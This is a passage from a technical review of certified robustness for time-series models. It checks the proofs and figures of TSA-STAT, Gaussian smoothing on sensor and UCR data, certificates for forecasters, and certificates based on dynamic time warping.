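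The main experiment used 1,000 draws, μ_P = 0.01 and a random Σ with 0.1 on its diagonal. On WISDM, 83% of test inputs have a bound of at least zero, and about 28% have a bound of at least 1. A bound of zero permits no change to the means, so the remaining 17% are inputs that the classifier got wrong or the algorithm declined, although the paper describes them as vulnerable to attack.

The following check of the proof, including the worked figures, is this reference's own reading.

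### The proof covers offsets only

The two batches differ by a constant shift of each channel. Comparing them can show that adding the offset μ_P to the window does not change the most frequent answer. But the stated conclusion covers every window with similar means, most of which are not offset copies of the original. They include a flat line and windows from other activities, as the comparison of the mean set with the Euclidean ball showed.

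The divergence argument does not close this gap. Suppose the noise adds one random constant to each channel. Every noisy copy of a walking window is then the same window with its channels shifted up or down, and every noisy copy of the flat line is still flat. The two sets of copies have no point in common, so the divergence between their distributions is infinite and the lemma gives no information. With fresh noise at every time step the distributions do overlap, but their divergence depends on the full Euclidean distance between the windows, not on the windows' means.

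Belkhouja and Doppa say the shifted noise mimics the perturbation an attacker might make. But random noise with a given mean represents an attack poorly, because an attacker chooses all 600 changes together.

They also state the conclusion for the base classifier, but the lemma is about the smoothed classifier, which returns the most frequent answer under noise.

A smaller slip is that the certified region is centred on the shifted window, because K comes from the frequencies in the shifted batch. At the original window, the guaranteed bound is only δ minus the largest entry of μ_P. With μ_P = 0.01 the reduction is trivial, and using the frequencies from the unshifted batch removes it and makes the shifted batch unnecessary. Li and colleagues do not draw a shifted batch. Belkhouja and Doppa also swap the two distributions in the lemma, but this does not affect the result because the divergence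 between Gaussians of equal covariance is the same in both directions.

### The covariance matrix needs inverting

For two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance matrix Σ, the Rényi divergence is

(α/2) · (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂).

*Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (2025) quotes this formula from Gil, Alajaji and Linder's *Rényi Divergence Measures for Commonly Used Univariate Continuous Distributions*. Belkhouja and Doppa cite the same source but print the formula with Σ in place of Σ⁻¹. The error is in both the journal version and the preprint of their paper, and it carries through to the theorem and the algorithm.

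An offset of 1 m/s² is harder to detect under heavy noise than under faint noise, so the divergence has to fall as the noise grows, as it does in the correct version. In the published formula it rises, so reducing the noise would raise the certified bound without limit, as long as the class frequencies stayed the same.

The published formula also has the wrong units. For three channels with independent noise of variance 0.1 and frequencies of 0.99 and 0.01, it gives a bound of 3.48 when the readings are in m/s². Converting the same data and noise to cm/s² gives 0.0348 cm/s², which is ten thousand times smaller. With Σ inverted, the bound is 0.348 m/s² or 34.8 cm/s², which are equal. The published bound is therefore ten times too large for Σ = 0.1 I, where I is the identity matrix, and it would be too small for noise with a variance above 1.

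Belkhouja and Doppa plotted a second set of curves for several noise variances. The curves fell faster at higher variance, from which Belkhouja and Doppa inferred that inputs are less stable under stronger noise. But S is in the denominator of their formula, so the bound shrinks as the variance grows even if the classifier's answers do not change. Li and colleagues point out that, in their own formula, a higher noise level raises the bound, while the extra classification errors lower it.

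Replacing every entry of μ_P by the largest also fails when covariances are negative. Take two channels, each with variance 0.1, and a covariance of −0.09 between them. The elements of Σ add up to 0.02, since the negative entries cancel most of the positive ones. Offsets of +1 and −1 give μ_Pᵀ Σ μ_P = 0.38, nineteen times the supposed upper limit of 0.02. With a covariance of −0.1, the sum is zero and the certified bound is infinite. Belkhouja and Doppa generate Σ at random and do not mention excluding negative entries.

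They present the full covariance matrix as their main advance over Li and colleagues, whose method they mistakenly consider limited to series with one channel. Li and colleagues already applied their certificate to colour images, which have three channels, and a window of 3 by 200 readings is a list of 600 numbers. Their method can also handle a general covariance matrix Σ. *On the f-divergences between densities of a multivariate location or scale family* (2022) describes a change of variables that reduces any two Gaussians of equal covariance to two one-dimensional Gaussians of variance 1. The distance between the means of the reduced Gaussians is the square root of (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the original means, so the ordinary theorem applies once distance is measured with Σ⁻¹.

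### One draw per window or one per time step

In the theorem, μ_P has one entry per channel, but the noise has to fill a window of n channels and T time steps. Belkhouja and Doppa do not explain in the paper how they extend the noise across time steps. They may repeat a single draw at every step or make a new draw each time. Their released code would show which.

If the noise is independent from step to step, every time step provides separate evidence of the offset, and the divergence is T times as large. *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* includes such a sum, where a constant shift adds the same term for each coordinate. The certified offset shrinks by a factor of √T, which is about 14 for 200 time steps. In the example with Σ = 0.1 I, the correct bound falls from 0.348 to 0.025 m/s², and the published figure of 3.48 is about 141 times too large.

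The certificate is also not new when fresh noise is drawn at each step, because it is then the Euclidean certificate of Li and colleagues, reported only for the offsets within the ball.

### Raw counts and unanimous votes

The algorithm puts the observed class frequencies into the formula for K, but these are estimates from a finite sample, so the result is also an estimate and not a certificate. Li and colleagues instead use the ends of 95% confidence intervals. If 999 of 1,000 copies get the same class, the raw frequencies give K = 2.58. At the one-in-a-thousand error level that Cohen and colleagues use, the lower confidence bound is 0.9908, which reduces K to 1.93 and the certified bound by a quarter.

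When all the copies agree, t(α) becomes infinite for α above 1, and the algorithm returns the size of μ_P instead of an infinite bound. A window with unanimous votes can therefore get a smaller bound than one with nearly unanimous votes. With μ_P = 0.01 and Σ = 0.1 I on three channels, a window with 999 of 1,000 votes gets a bound of 4.70, while one with all 1,000 gets 0.01. If the published curves follow the algorithm as printed, the most stable windows are among those with the smallest bounds. A confidence bound also removes this problem, since it never reaches 1.

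### Standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis

Belkhouja and Doppa add a lemma stating that a certified bound on the mean yields certified bounds on the other statistics. But adding a constant to a channel does not change its standard deviation, skewness or kurtosis. A proof about such offsets therefore does not show what happens when those statistics change, and a derivation from δ alone cannot show it either.

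The TSA-STAT argument for skewness treats the average of (xᵢ − μ)³ as a function of μ alone, with the readings xᵢ fixed. In an actual series, μ is the mean of the readings, so it can't change unless they do. Adding the same offset to every reading shifts μ by that amount too, which leaves every difference xᵢ − μ unchanged.

The kurtosis argument also contains a calculus error. Belkhouja and Doppa state that the derivative of the average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ with respect to μ is never zero, and conclude that the average only rises or only falls as μ increases. But the average goes to infinity as μ goes to positive or negative infinity, so it has a minimum, where the derivative is zero.

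An offset does change the root mean square. If a channel's mean is m and the offset is b, the mean of the squared readings changes by 2mb + b². On a channel with a mean of 9.8 m/s², typical of an axis pointing along gravity, an offset of 0.1 changes the mean square by 1.97. The published expression for the maximum, δ² + σ², does not contain m, so it cannot be right for such a channel.

### What the reported curve can mean

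These corrections allow a different reading of the WISDM result. Under the published formula with Σ = 0.1 I, a window reaches a bound of 1 once the classifier assigns about 75% of its noisy copies to one class and the rest to another, which is a modest level of stability.

On the more favourable reading, each channel gets a single random constant. With 0.1 on the diagonal of Σ, the corrected formula then gives at most 0.47 for 999 votes out of 1,000, whatever the off-diagonal entries are. A unanimous vote, evaluated with a confidence bound and the sharper formula of Cohen and colleagues, gives at most 0.45. So even on this reading, that experiment could not have certified a change of 1 in all three channel means for any window, let alone for 28% of them.

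For a diagonal Σ, a published bound of 1 corresponds to a corrected bound of 0.1, or 0.007 with fresh noise at each time step. If the readings are in m/s², tilting a motionless phone by about 0.6 or 0.04 degrees, respectively, shifts them by these amounts.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because when every model uses the same Σ, the error in the formula stretches the horizontal axis by the same factor for each. Belkhouja and Doppa found that training on TSA-STAT examples raised the HAPT curve by 20% at a bound of zero and by 10% at a bound of 1, and mostly did better than training with Gaussian noise. This suggests that TSA-STAT training makes the classifier's answers more stable under noise, although the treatment of unanimous votes distorts the curves to an unknown degree.

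Belkhouja and Doppa repeated the theorem and the lemma in a 2023 conference summary without changing the formula. CySER's *Security of Time Series Machine Learning* (2025), a set of slides from a summer workshop at Washington State University, where the method originated, still includes the lemma. The slides describe TSA-STAT as "too complex" for one example of a perturbation and move on to dynamic time warping, the basis of a later attack from the same group.

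### The certificate that remains

Corrected in these ways, the TSA-STAT certificate becomes the offset certificate from the discussion of tilt, extended to noise with covariance Σ across the channels. If pA is a lower confidence bound on the share of the most frequent class, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every vector of offsets b with

bᵀ Σ⁻¹ b < Φ⁻¹(pA)².

A general Σ lets an engineer favour some combinations of offsets over others. For two channels with noise level 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 and pA = 0.99, the certificate covers offsets of up to 1.10 m/s² when both channels shift in the same direction, but only 0.37 m/s² when they shift in opposite directions. With independent noise, the limit would be 0.82 m/s² in both cases.

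A single limit on the largest change in any mean, as in TSA-STAT, must hold for the worst combination of changes. In this example the limit would be 0.37 m/s², which makes correlated noise look worse than independent noise. The benefit of correlation appears only if the engineer reports the whole ellipse of permitted offsets.

The corrected certificate does not protect against the TSA-STAT attack. The attack's polynomial has separate coefficients for every reading, and the windows it produces are generally not offset copies of the original. Belkhouja and Doppa also report no test of the attack on windows their algorithm had certified. Such a test might have exposed the gap between the proof and its stated conclusion.

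## Gaussian smoothing applied unchanged to time-series models

Several groups have applied Gaussian smoothing to time series just as it is used for images, without looking for suitable features. The proof still holds, but the radius means something different in practice. The worked figures in this section and the checks of published bounds are original to this report.

### The radius in sensor terms

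Dividing a Euclidean radius by the square root of the number of readings gives the root-mean-square change per reading. For a radius of 1.163 and the 200 readings of one channel, this is 0.082 m/s². If the phone recorded the same ten seconds at 100 Hz, the channel would have 1,000 readings and the change per reading would fall to 0.037 m/s². However, a classifier could then average the noise over more readings and might tolerate a higher noise level.

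Small timing errors can exceed the radius. If a sine wave of amplitude 1 m/s² that repeats every 20 samples, or once a second when sampled at 20 Hz, is delayed by one sample, the difference between the two waves is itself a sine wave with amplitude 2 sin(π/20) ≈ 0.313. Over 200 readings its norm is 0.313 × √100 ≈ 3.13, so the delayed wave lies far outside the ball. A delay of a tenth of a second gives a norm of 6.18. A one-sample delay fits inside the ball only if the wave takes at least 2.7 seconds per cycle, which is much slower than walking.

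More noise would enlarge the certified ball, but with pA = 0.99, covering the one-sample delay takes a noise level of 1.35 m/s², nearly twice the standard deviation of the wave. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) uses a different image certificate, Wasserstein smoothing, which measures how far the contents of a signal have to move, so it suits small displacements better.

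### What the Euclidean ball gets right

*Position* (2025) describes smoothing certificates as guarantees against additive perturbations, and some sensor problems are additive. Electronic noise adds a small random error to each reading, and an attacker with access to the cable or data link can add a weak signal. With a radius of 1.163, the certificate covers every added waveform on one channel that stays within 0.082 m/s² of zero, and larger ones if they are brief enough.

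The certificate is stricter than necessary for electronic noise alone. Independent errors of 0.04 m/s² on all 600 readings have a combined norm of about 0.98, which is most of the radius. But random errors rarely line up in the most damaging direction, so they typically move the window only about 0.04 towards the boundary of the worst-case half-space classifier. The certificate is more useful against a deliberate signal of limited strength, which can point straight towards the boundary.

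Unlike TSA-STAT, the Euclidean method has a sound proof and doesn't require the engineer to choose features. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) applies Gaussian smoothing unchanged to gas sensing.

### Smoothed classifiers on six data sets

Dong and colleagues carried out the main test on time-series classification in 2024. They used six data sets from the UCR archive: Chlorine Concentration, Synthetic Control, Cylinder-Bell-Funnel (CBF), and CricketX, CricketY and CricketZ, which record motion along three axes. Each series has 60 to 300 readings, and each data set has 3 to 12 classes. They trained three kinds of network: InceptionTime (convolutional), LSTM-FCN (partly recurrent) and MACNN (which uses attention).

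They trained each network with Gaussian noise at levels from 0.1 to 1.6 and certified it at the same level, using 1,000 noisy copies per series. They compared a single network with three ensembles. One, a deep ensemble, averages the outputs of five separately trained networks. The other two are self-ensembles, in which one network processes five masked versions of each noisy copy. A mask sets about a tenth of the readings to zero, either at scattered points or in continuous stretches.

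The masks stay fixed during certification, so the five masks and the network together form a single deterministic base classifier, and the smoothing theorem applies to it.

For InceptionTime, the average certified radius and the accuracy were:

| Data set | Noise level | Single network | Deep ensemble | Scattered masks | Continuous masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine Concentration | 0.1 | 0.144 / 82.1% | 0.162 / 82.0% | 0.156 / 76.4% | 0.146 / 81.0% |
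| Chlorine Concentration | 0.4 | 0.243 / 59.5% | 0.361 / 61.7% | 0.532 / 58.5% | 0.540 / 60.4% |
| Chlorine Concentration | 1.6 | 3.228 / 54.8% | 3.654 / 54.7% | 3.265 / 54.9% | 3.752 / 54.5% |
| Synthetic Control | 0.4 | 0.902 / 99.7% | 0.912 / 99.7% | 0.808 / 84.0% | 0.776 / 91.0% |
| Synthetic Control | 1.6 | 1.182 / 98.7% | 1.196 / 98.3% | 1.469 / 45.0% | 1.315 / 65.7% |
| CBF | 1.6 | 2.051 / 93.1% | 1.980 / 95.6% | 1.956 / 90.9% | 1.967 / 95.9% |
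| CricketX | 0.4 | 0.814 / 83.1% | 0.862 / 84.6% | 0.862 / 84.4% | 0.874 / 81.5% |
| CricketX | 1.6 | 2.078 / 78.5% | 2.182 / 78.7% | 2.189 / 75.4% | 2.182 / 74.4% |

On CricketX, the single network's accuracy is only about four points lower at a noise level of 1.6 than at 0.1, even though the stronger noise exceeds the signal if the series are standardised. The movements probably unfold over many readings, so the network can average out much of the noise. A radius of 2.078 over 300 readings is a root-mean-square change of 0.12, or 12% of a standardised series' standard deviation. Even this radius covers a one-sample delay only for oscillations that take more than about 52 readings per cycle.

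On Chlorine Concentration, by contrast, the average radius rises to more than 3 as accuracy falls to about 55%. At the highest noise level, all twelve combinations of network and method have accuracies between 53.7% and 55.1%. This narrow range suggests that the classifiers return the same class for nearly every series. A classifier that always returns the same class has an unlimited certified radius but no practical value. Belkhouja and Doppa found series of different classes only 0.3 apart in this data set, so a radius of 3 around one of them also covers series with other labels.

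The published average radii must either include wrong predictions at their full radii or leave them out, whereas a measure of useful robustness should count them as zero. At a noise level of 1.6, with 1,000 copies and an error level of 0.001, no series can have a radius above 3.94. If only 54.8% of the series contributed and the rest counted as zero, the average could not exceed 2.16, but the published figure is 3.228. Dong and colleagues also plot certified accuracy against radius, which is a better guide because it counts only correct predictions. On Chlorine Concentration, these curves fall more slowly for the ensembles than for the single network.

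The average radius that Dong and colleagues report for CBF, 0.248, is also larger than their formula allows. They use the Rényi-divergence formula of Li and colleagues, which gives at most 0.203 from 1,000 unanimous votes at a noise level of 0.1. The formula of Cohen and colleagues gives up to 0.246, so the published values may come from that formula with slightly looser confidence intervals. The small excess over 0.246 means that the stated error level of 0.001 probably does not hold exactly.

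### The variance argument for ensembles

Dong and colleagues explain the benefit of an ensemble through the classification margin, which is the score of class A minus the score of a rival. The margin varies across noisy copies of the input. If it is roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, class A beats that rival with probability Φ(μ/s). An ensemble reduces s, which raises the probability of A and therefore the certified radius.

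Averaging m outputs with correlation ζ multiplies the variance by (1 + ζ(m − 1))/m, so averaging five outputs with a correlation of 0.5 leaves 60% of the variance. With two classes, the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a radius of σμ/s, where μ is the mean margin and s is its standard deviation. Reducing the variance to 60% therefore increases the radius by a factor of 1/√0.6, or about 1.29. For example, if σ = 0.5 and μ/s = 1.5 before averaging, the radius grows from 0.75 to 0.97.

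The argument requires a positive average margin. If the network usually predicts the wrong class under noise, averaging makes it more consistently wrong and gives the wrong answer a larger certificate.

The researchers also claim a further reduction because masks make the output less sensitive to noise. With 90% of the readings kept, they multiply the noise variance by 0.9², or 0.81, and assume that the average output stays the same. In a linear model without a constant term, masking cannot help, because averaging over many masks shrinks the signal and the noise by the same 10% and leaves the ratio μ/s unchanged. Masking could help a neural network that learns to fill in the missing readings, but that may not happen with every dataset or network.

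Masks more than doubled the average radius on Chlorine Concentration at σ = 0.4, but they reduced accuracy by up to half on Synthetic Control, whose series have only 60 readings. They also lowered accuracy for LSTM-FCN in most cases. On CricketX at σ = 0.1, for example, scattered masks lowered it from 72.8% to 68.5%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent network's sensitivity to missing values, whereas a convolution can use neighbouring readings. The deep ensemble is less likely to reduce accuracy.

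### Attacks and computing cost

Dong and colleagues also attacked the classifiers trained at σ = 0.4 with projected gradient descent, which searches within a given Euclidean distance for a change that fools the classifier. On Chlorine Concentration, changes of size 0.25 fooled the unprotected network on 98% of series, the single smoothed network on 55% and the scattered-mask ensemble on 24%. At size 1.0, the rates were 100%, 96% and 84%.

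On CricketX, changes of size 1.0 fooled the unprotected network on 67% of series and the single smoothed network on 32%. At this noise level, 1,000 copies are too few to certify any series to a distance of 1.0, but the attack failed on about two thirds of the series. The certificate is therefore conservative on this data set, though a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

The masked networks took about as long to train as a single network, while the deep ensemble took 4.8 to 5.6 times as long. Masking does not speed up certification, because each certificate still requires 5,000 network runs, five for each noisy copy. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names slow prediction and certification as the main weakness of randomised smoothing.

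### When the output is a number

A smoothed forecaster returns the average of its forecasts on noisy copies of the input, so its certificate limits how far that average can move rather than guaranteeing a class. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026), whose main subject is a detector certified under dynamic time warping, quotes the standard bound for outputs with a known range. If the output lies between 0 and 1 and the smoothed value is g, then after a perturbation of Euclidean size r the new value lies between Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + r/σ).

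Suppose a forecast of electricity demand can lie between 0 and 100 megawatts and the smoothed forecast is 60. With σ = 0.5 and an input change of size 0.1, the bound guarantees that the smoothed forecast stays between 52.1 and 67.5 megawatts. A wider range of possible outputs would weaken the guarantee, even if no forecast ever fell in the extra range. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) restricts the worst case by adding information such as the forecaster's mean and variance under noise.

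Its certificate is centred on the model's own prediction, which is available when the model is in use. *TrajRS* (2026), a paper on predicting where pedestrians will walk, instead certifies that predicted paths stay within a safety distance of the true path. This is closer to what a driver cares about, but the true path is unknown when the prediction is made, so the certificate is useful for testing but cannot be used to approve an individual forecast on the road.

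Averages can also mislead when several outcomes are plausible. If a pedestrian may turn left or right, the average path goes straight ahead. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* divides the possible outputs into regions and bounds the probability that a prediction falls in each one under every perturbation up to a given size. It also trims outlying predictions before averaging, which tightens the bound.

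### When the output is a distribution

Many forecasting models output a probability distribution for each future value. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, measure changes in such a forecast with the Wasserstein distance, which for a single future value is the average difference between matching quantiles of the old and new distributions. For an electricity demand forecast, a distance of 2 megawatts means the quantiles have moved by 2 megawatts on average.

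Their first theorem limits this movement per unit of Euclidean input change by

(1/σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr,

where G(r) is the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most r, and φ is the standard normal density. If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the limit is s/σ. With s = 10 megawatts and noise of 0.5 megawatts on the input readings, the forecast could move by up to 20 times the size of the input change. A tight guarantee needs input noise of about the same size as the forecast's own uncertainty.

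Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, object that this theorem holds only as the perturbation shrinks to zero. They overlook a later corollary, in which Yoon and colleagues extend the result to perturbations of any size for forecasters that rarely produce extreme values. The corollary proves only that a suitable constant exists, so an operator would still have to calculate one.

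Liu and colleagues instead bound the change in the probability that the forecast stays below given thresholds. For d series together, their bound is √d · ‖δ‖/σ. With ten series and σ = 0.5, it reaches 1 at a perturbation of size 0.158 and gives no information about larger perturbations, since no probability can change by more than 1.

The factor √d is unnecessary. The probability is an average, over the noise, of numbers between 0 and 1, so moving the centre of the noise by ‖δ‖ can change it by at most 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1, whatever the number of series. For a perturbation of size 0.158, this bound is 12.6%, which an operator could use.

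The printed algorithm also does not match the theorem. The theorem concerns a mixture, in which each noisy copy contributes its own possible future values. The algorithm averages the sampled futures, which would make the forecast look much more certain than the mixture. To match the theorem, the software has to keep the samples separate, as Yoon and colleagues' algorithm does.

### Which input changes the forecasting proofs cover

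Both proofs cover additive changes of limited Euclidean size to past readings. Yoon and colleagues also consider a false new reading, after which the forecaster should keep its earlier predictions for later times roughly unchanged. They add noise to the new reading and to the model's own intermediate forecasts, and prove a bound that depends on how far the new reading is from the model's prediction. This covers a bad reading at the end of the series, but not a recording whose peaks all arrive slightly late.

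In their tests against additive attacks, the researchers made the noise proportional to each reading and measured the attacks in relative terms too. They note that the theory then applies to a version of the forecaster rescaled around each input. That version keeps the noise scale of the original readings. A deployed system has only the altered readings and scales its noise to those, so the additive theorem, which assumes the same noise at the original and altered inputs, does not directly cover it. A reading of zero also receives no noise, so smoothing does not protect it.

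Smoothing usually reduced the error of DeepAR, a widely used neural forecaster, under moderate and strong attacks, but sometimes increased it slightly under weak ones. Training on noisy data helped more and, unexpectedly, also tended to improve ordinary forecasts. Combining the two often worked best against strong attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested a less direct attack, which alters the history of related series but not the target series. On electricity data, altering one of the nine other series raised the undefended model's forecast error by 20%, and altering five raised it by 102%. With all nine altered, the error was 0.828 without a defence and 0.833 with smoothing. A forecaster trained against simulated attacks has no certificate, but its error was lower, at 0.750. Its advantage was much larger on traffic data, where its error was 0.197, compared with 0.424 for smoothing. Smoothing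 probably gave little protection because changes spread over many readings add up to a large Euclidean size, at which the smoothing bound no longer restricts the forecast.

### Pretrained forecasters and the cost of sampling

Time-series foundation models are forecasters pretrained on data from many fields and applied to new series without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of them, including TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai. Small changes to the input could reverse a forecast's trend, add drift or change its scale. No certificate for such a model appears to have been published by October 2026.

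Zhang and colleagues consider a single norm too crude for these attacks, so they limit both the share of altered readings and the size of each change. A large enough Euclidean ball covers every perturbation within these two limits. For 200 readings with at most 10% altered, a radius of 1.163 covers changes of up to 0.26 per reading. But the ball also includes many perturbations that the limits exclude, such as a change of 1.1 to one reading.

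In principle, smoothing suits pretrained models because it needs only their outputs. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) lists the absence of retraining as one of smoothing's main advantages. But a valid certificate can still be too small to be useful. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy on images drops sharply if the base model was not trained on noisy inputs. It is an open question whether the large forecasting models cope better with noise, and each certificate would still require many runs of a large network.

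Quantum computers might eventually reduce the number of samples needed. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (Franco, Kempkes et al., 2024) uses Grover's search algorithm, which needs roughly the square root of the usual number of samples, so 100,000 would become a few hundred, ignoring constant factors. The reduction was clearest when the number of samples was large. The method requires bit strings as input, so it first converts each series into a "bag of words", and the noise flips bits instead of adding Gaussian errors. The certificate therefore holds up to a certain number of flipped bits, and an engineer would still have to work out which changes to the sensor readings stay within that limit.

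## Dynamic time warping: from a Euclidean ball to a set of aligned series

A walking signal that arrives one sample late lies outside the Euclidean ball, because Euclidean distance compares each reading only with the reading at the same time step. Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns the time steps of two series to match them as closely as possible, then measures the remaining differences. Researchers have used it for an attack, a training method and, in 2025, a certificate for anomaly detectors. That certificate still relies on a Euclidean ball, which severely limits the windows it can cover.

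### Aligning two series

An alignment matches the readings of two series in order. It starts by matching the first readings, ends by matching the last, and at each step moves forward one reading in one series or in both. Every reading therefore has at least one match in the other series, and may have several. The DTW distance is the square root of the smallest total squared difference between matched readings over all alignments.

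Lemire (2008), in *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound*, gives the example x = 0, 1, 1, 0 and y = 0, 1, 0, 0. The Euclidean distance is 1 because only the third readings differ. To find the DTW distance, a program fills in a table with a cell for each pair of readings, one from each series. Each cell's total is the squared difference between its two readings plus the smallest total among the cells directly above, directly left and diagonally above-left.

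| | y₁ = 0 | y₂ = 1 | y₃ = 0 | y₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x₃ = 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x₄ = 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom-right cell holds the squared DTW distance, which is 0. The best alignment pairs the single 1 in y with both 1s in x, and the final 0 in x with the last two 0s in y.

Without a limit, an alignment could pair readings from opposite ends of a recording. Engineers therefore usually allow pairs only between readings at most w steps apart, a restriction called the Sakoe–Chiba band. With w = 0, DTW is the Euclidean distance.

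DTW is not a metric, because different series can have distance zero, as in the table, and because the triangle inequality fails. For example, if each digit is one measurement, the distance is 1 between 00000 and 00100 and 0 between 00100 and 01110, but √3 ≈ 1.73 between 00000 and 01110. DTW is still symmetric, so a certificate at an altered input also covers the original.

The DTW distance between 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 is zero, so a classifier with a positive certified DTW radius at the first series must give the same answer for the second. It must therefore ignore how long the signal stays high. That may be right for a slow step but wrong for a heartbeat, where the length of a pause can be the symptom. DTW also doesn't reduce the distance caused by tilt. Raising a flat channel of 200 readings by 0.082 m/s² gives a DTW distance of 1.16, the same as the Euclidean distance.

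### An attack and a training method

*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, by Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), introduces the DTW-AR attack. They prove that the set of series within a given DTW distance strictly contains the Euclidean ball of the same size, since pairing each reading with the reading at the same time step is one of the permitted alignments. They conclude that DTW suits time series better than Euclidean distance.

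The theorem alone does not support that conclusion. If a Euclidean ball reaches into another class, the DTW set with the same bound does too, because it contains the ball. The Chlorine Concentration series that are 0.3 apart in Euclidean distance are at most 0.3 apart under DTW. DTW can help only if a smaller bound still includes the harmless timing changes.

Belkhouja and colleagues mapped the Synthetic Control series in two dimensions and found that the classes formed clearer clusters under DTW than under Euclidean distance. In WISDM, they found series of different classes within a Euclidean distance of 2 of each other, while two norm-based attacks needed a setting of at least 2 to fool the network on more than 70% of series.

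An attack that recomputes the best alignment after every change is slow, because the table has T² cells. DTW-AR instead picks one random alignment at the start and keeps it, so each step takes time proportional to T. The total difference along any fixed alignment is at least the DTW distance, so an altered series that stays within the limit along that alignment also stays within it under DTW. A second term in the loss rewards Euclidean distance from the original, which steers the search towards series that norm-based defences do not cover. Different random alignments lead to different altered series.

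With full access to the network, DTW-AR made it predict the attacker's chosen class for every input. Belkhouja and colleagues then trained networks on the altered series. On Heartbeat, a set of heart-sound recordings, accuracy on unaltered data rose from 70% to 75%, whereas each norm-based training method lowered accuracy on at least one data set. This fits the claim that DTW preserves the true class better, though the altered series kept the labels of their originals.

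A second method by the same researchers builds the distance into training directly. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, search for the perturbation of each training series that most increases the model's loss, subtract a penalty for distance from the original, and adjust the model to reduce the result. For the distance they use the global alignment kernel, which combines all alignments instead of selecting the best:

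k(x, x′) = Σ exp(−d_π(x, x′)/ν),

where π runs over the alignments, d_π is the total difference along π, and ν is a smoothing parameter. The distance −ν · ln k is differentiable, which the minimum in DTW is not. It falls short of DTW by at most ν times the logarithm of the number of alignments. Two series of 200 steps have about e³⁴⁸ alignments, so the gap can reach 348ν, and ν has to be small for the two measures to agree.

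The training algorithm samples a few alignments at a time, and Belkhouja and colleagues prove a convergence rate for it. Their theorem is about optimising the model's weights and does not guarantee that a trained model gives the same answer for every series within some DTW distance of a new input.

### Taking the median of the noisy scores

*Fortifying Time Series* (Shijie Liu, Alpcan, Leckie and Erfani, NeurIPS 2025) offers such a guarantee for anomaly detectors. These detectors compute a score for each window and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold γ. The bound for averaged forecasts does not apply here because it needs a known minimum and maximum, and the score has no fixed range.

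*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) had already addressed the same problem for the coordinates of objects in photographs. Its method, percentile smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and reports a percentile of the outputs, usually the median, instead of the mean, because a few extreme outputs barely affect the median.

The proof uses the theory for classifiers. Whether a noisy copy scores below a given level is a yes-or-no question, so the probability of a yes obeys the same bound as a class probability. For every perturbation of Euclidean size up to r, the new p-th percentile therefore lies between two percentiles of the original scores, those at

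Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

For the median with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, these are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. If the 15.9th percentile of the noisy scores is above γ, the alarm stays on under any perturbation of size up to 0.5.

For an alarm that depends on one threshold, this adds nothing to the ordinary method. The median score exceeds γ exactly when more than half of the noisy copies score above γ. If a share q of them does, the largest valid r is σ · Φ⁻¹(q), the same radius that Cohen and colleagues give for a two-class majority vote.

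### From the ball to the aligned series

*Fortifying Time Series* obtains a DTW certificate by showing that every series within some DTW distance e of the input x lies inside the Euclidean ball of radius r. A defender therefore needs a lower bound on the DTW distance from x to any series outside the ball, whereas an attacker can use an upper bound, as DTW-AR does.

The Keogh bound is a lower bound on DTW, as Lemire proves. For each time step, the largest and smallest values of x within w steps form an upper and a lower envelope around x. An alignment that stays within this band of w steps can pair a reading of the altered series x′ only with values between the envelopes at that step, so any amount by which x′ falls outside them must count as a difference. The Keogh bound is the Euclidean norm of these amounts. *Exact Indexing of Time Series under Dynamic Time Warping* (2020) states that the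 result requires series of equal length and alignments that stay within the band. The certificate has the same limits, so it does not cover a series that is similar to x only after a shift of more than w steps.

The smallest Keogh bound among all series outside the ball can serve as e. If x′ has a DTW distance below e, its Keogh bound is also below e, so x′ must be inside the ball, where the prediction is constant.

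Let the slack Δᵢ be the distance from x at step i to the farther envelope, combined over the channels where there are several. Write R for the Euclidean norm of all the slacks and M for the largest one. The theorem in *Fortifying Time Series* gives

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and e = 0 otherwise.

The threshold is at R because, if r is smaller than R, some series outside the ball still fit between the envelopes and so have a Keogh bound of zero. The Euclidean ball can therefore yield a DTW certificate only if it is large enough to contain the warped copies.

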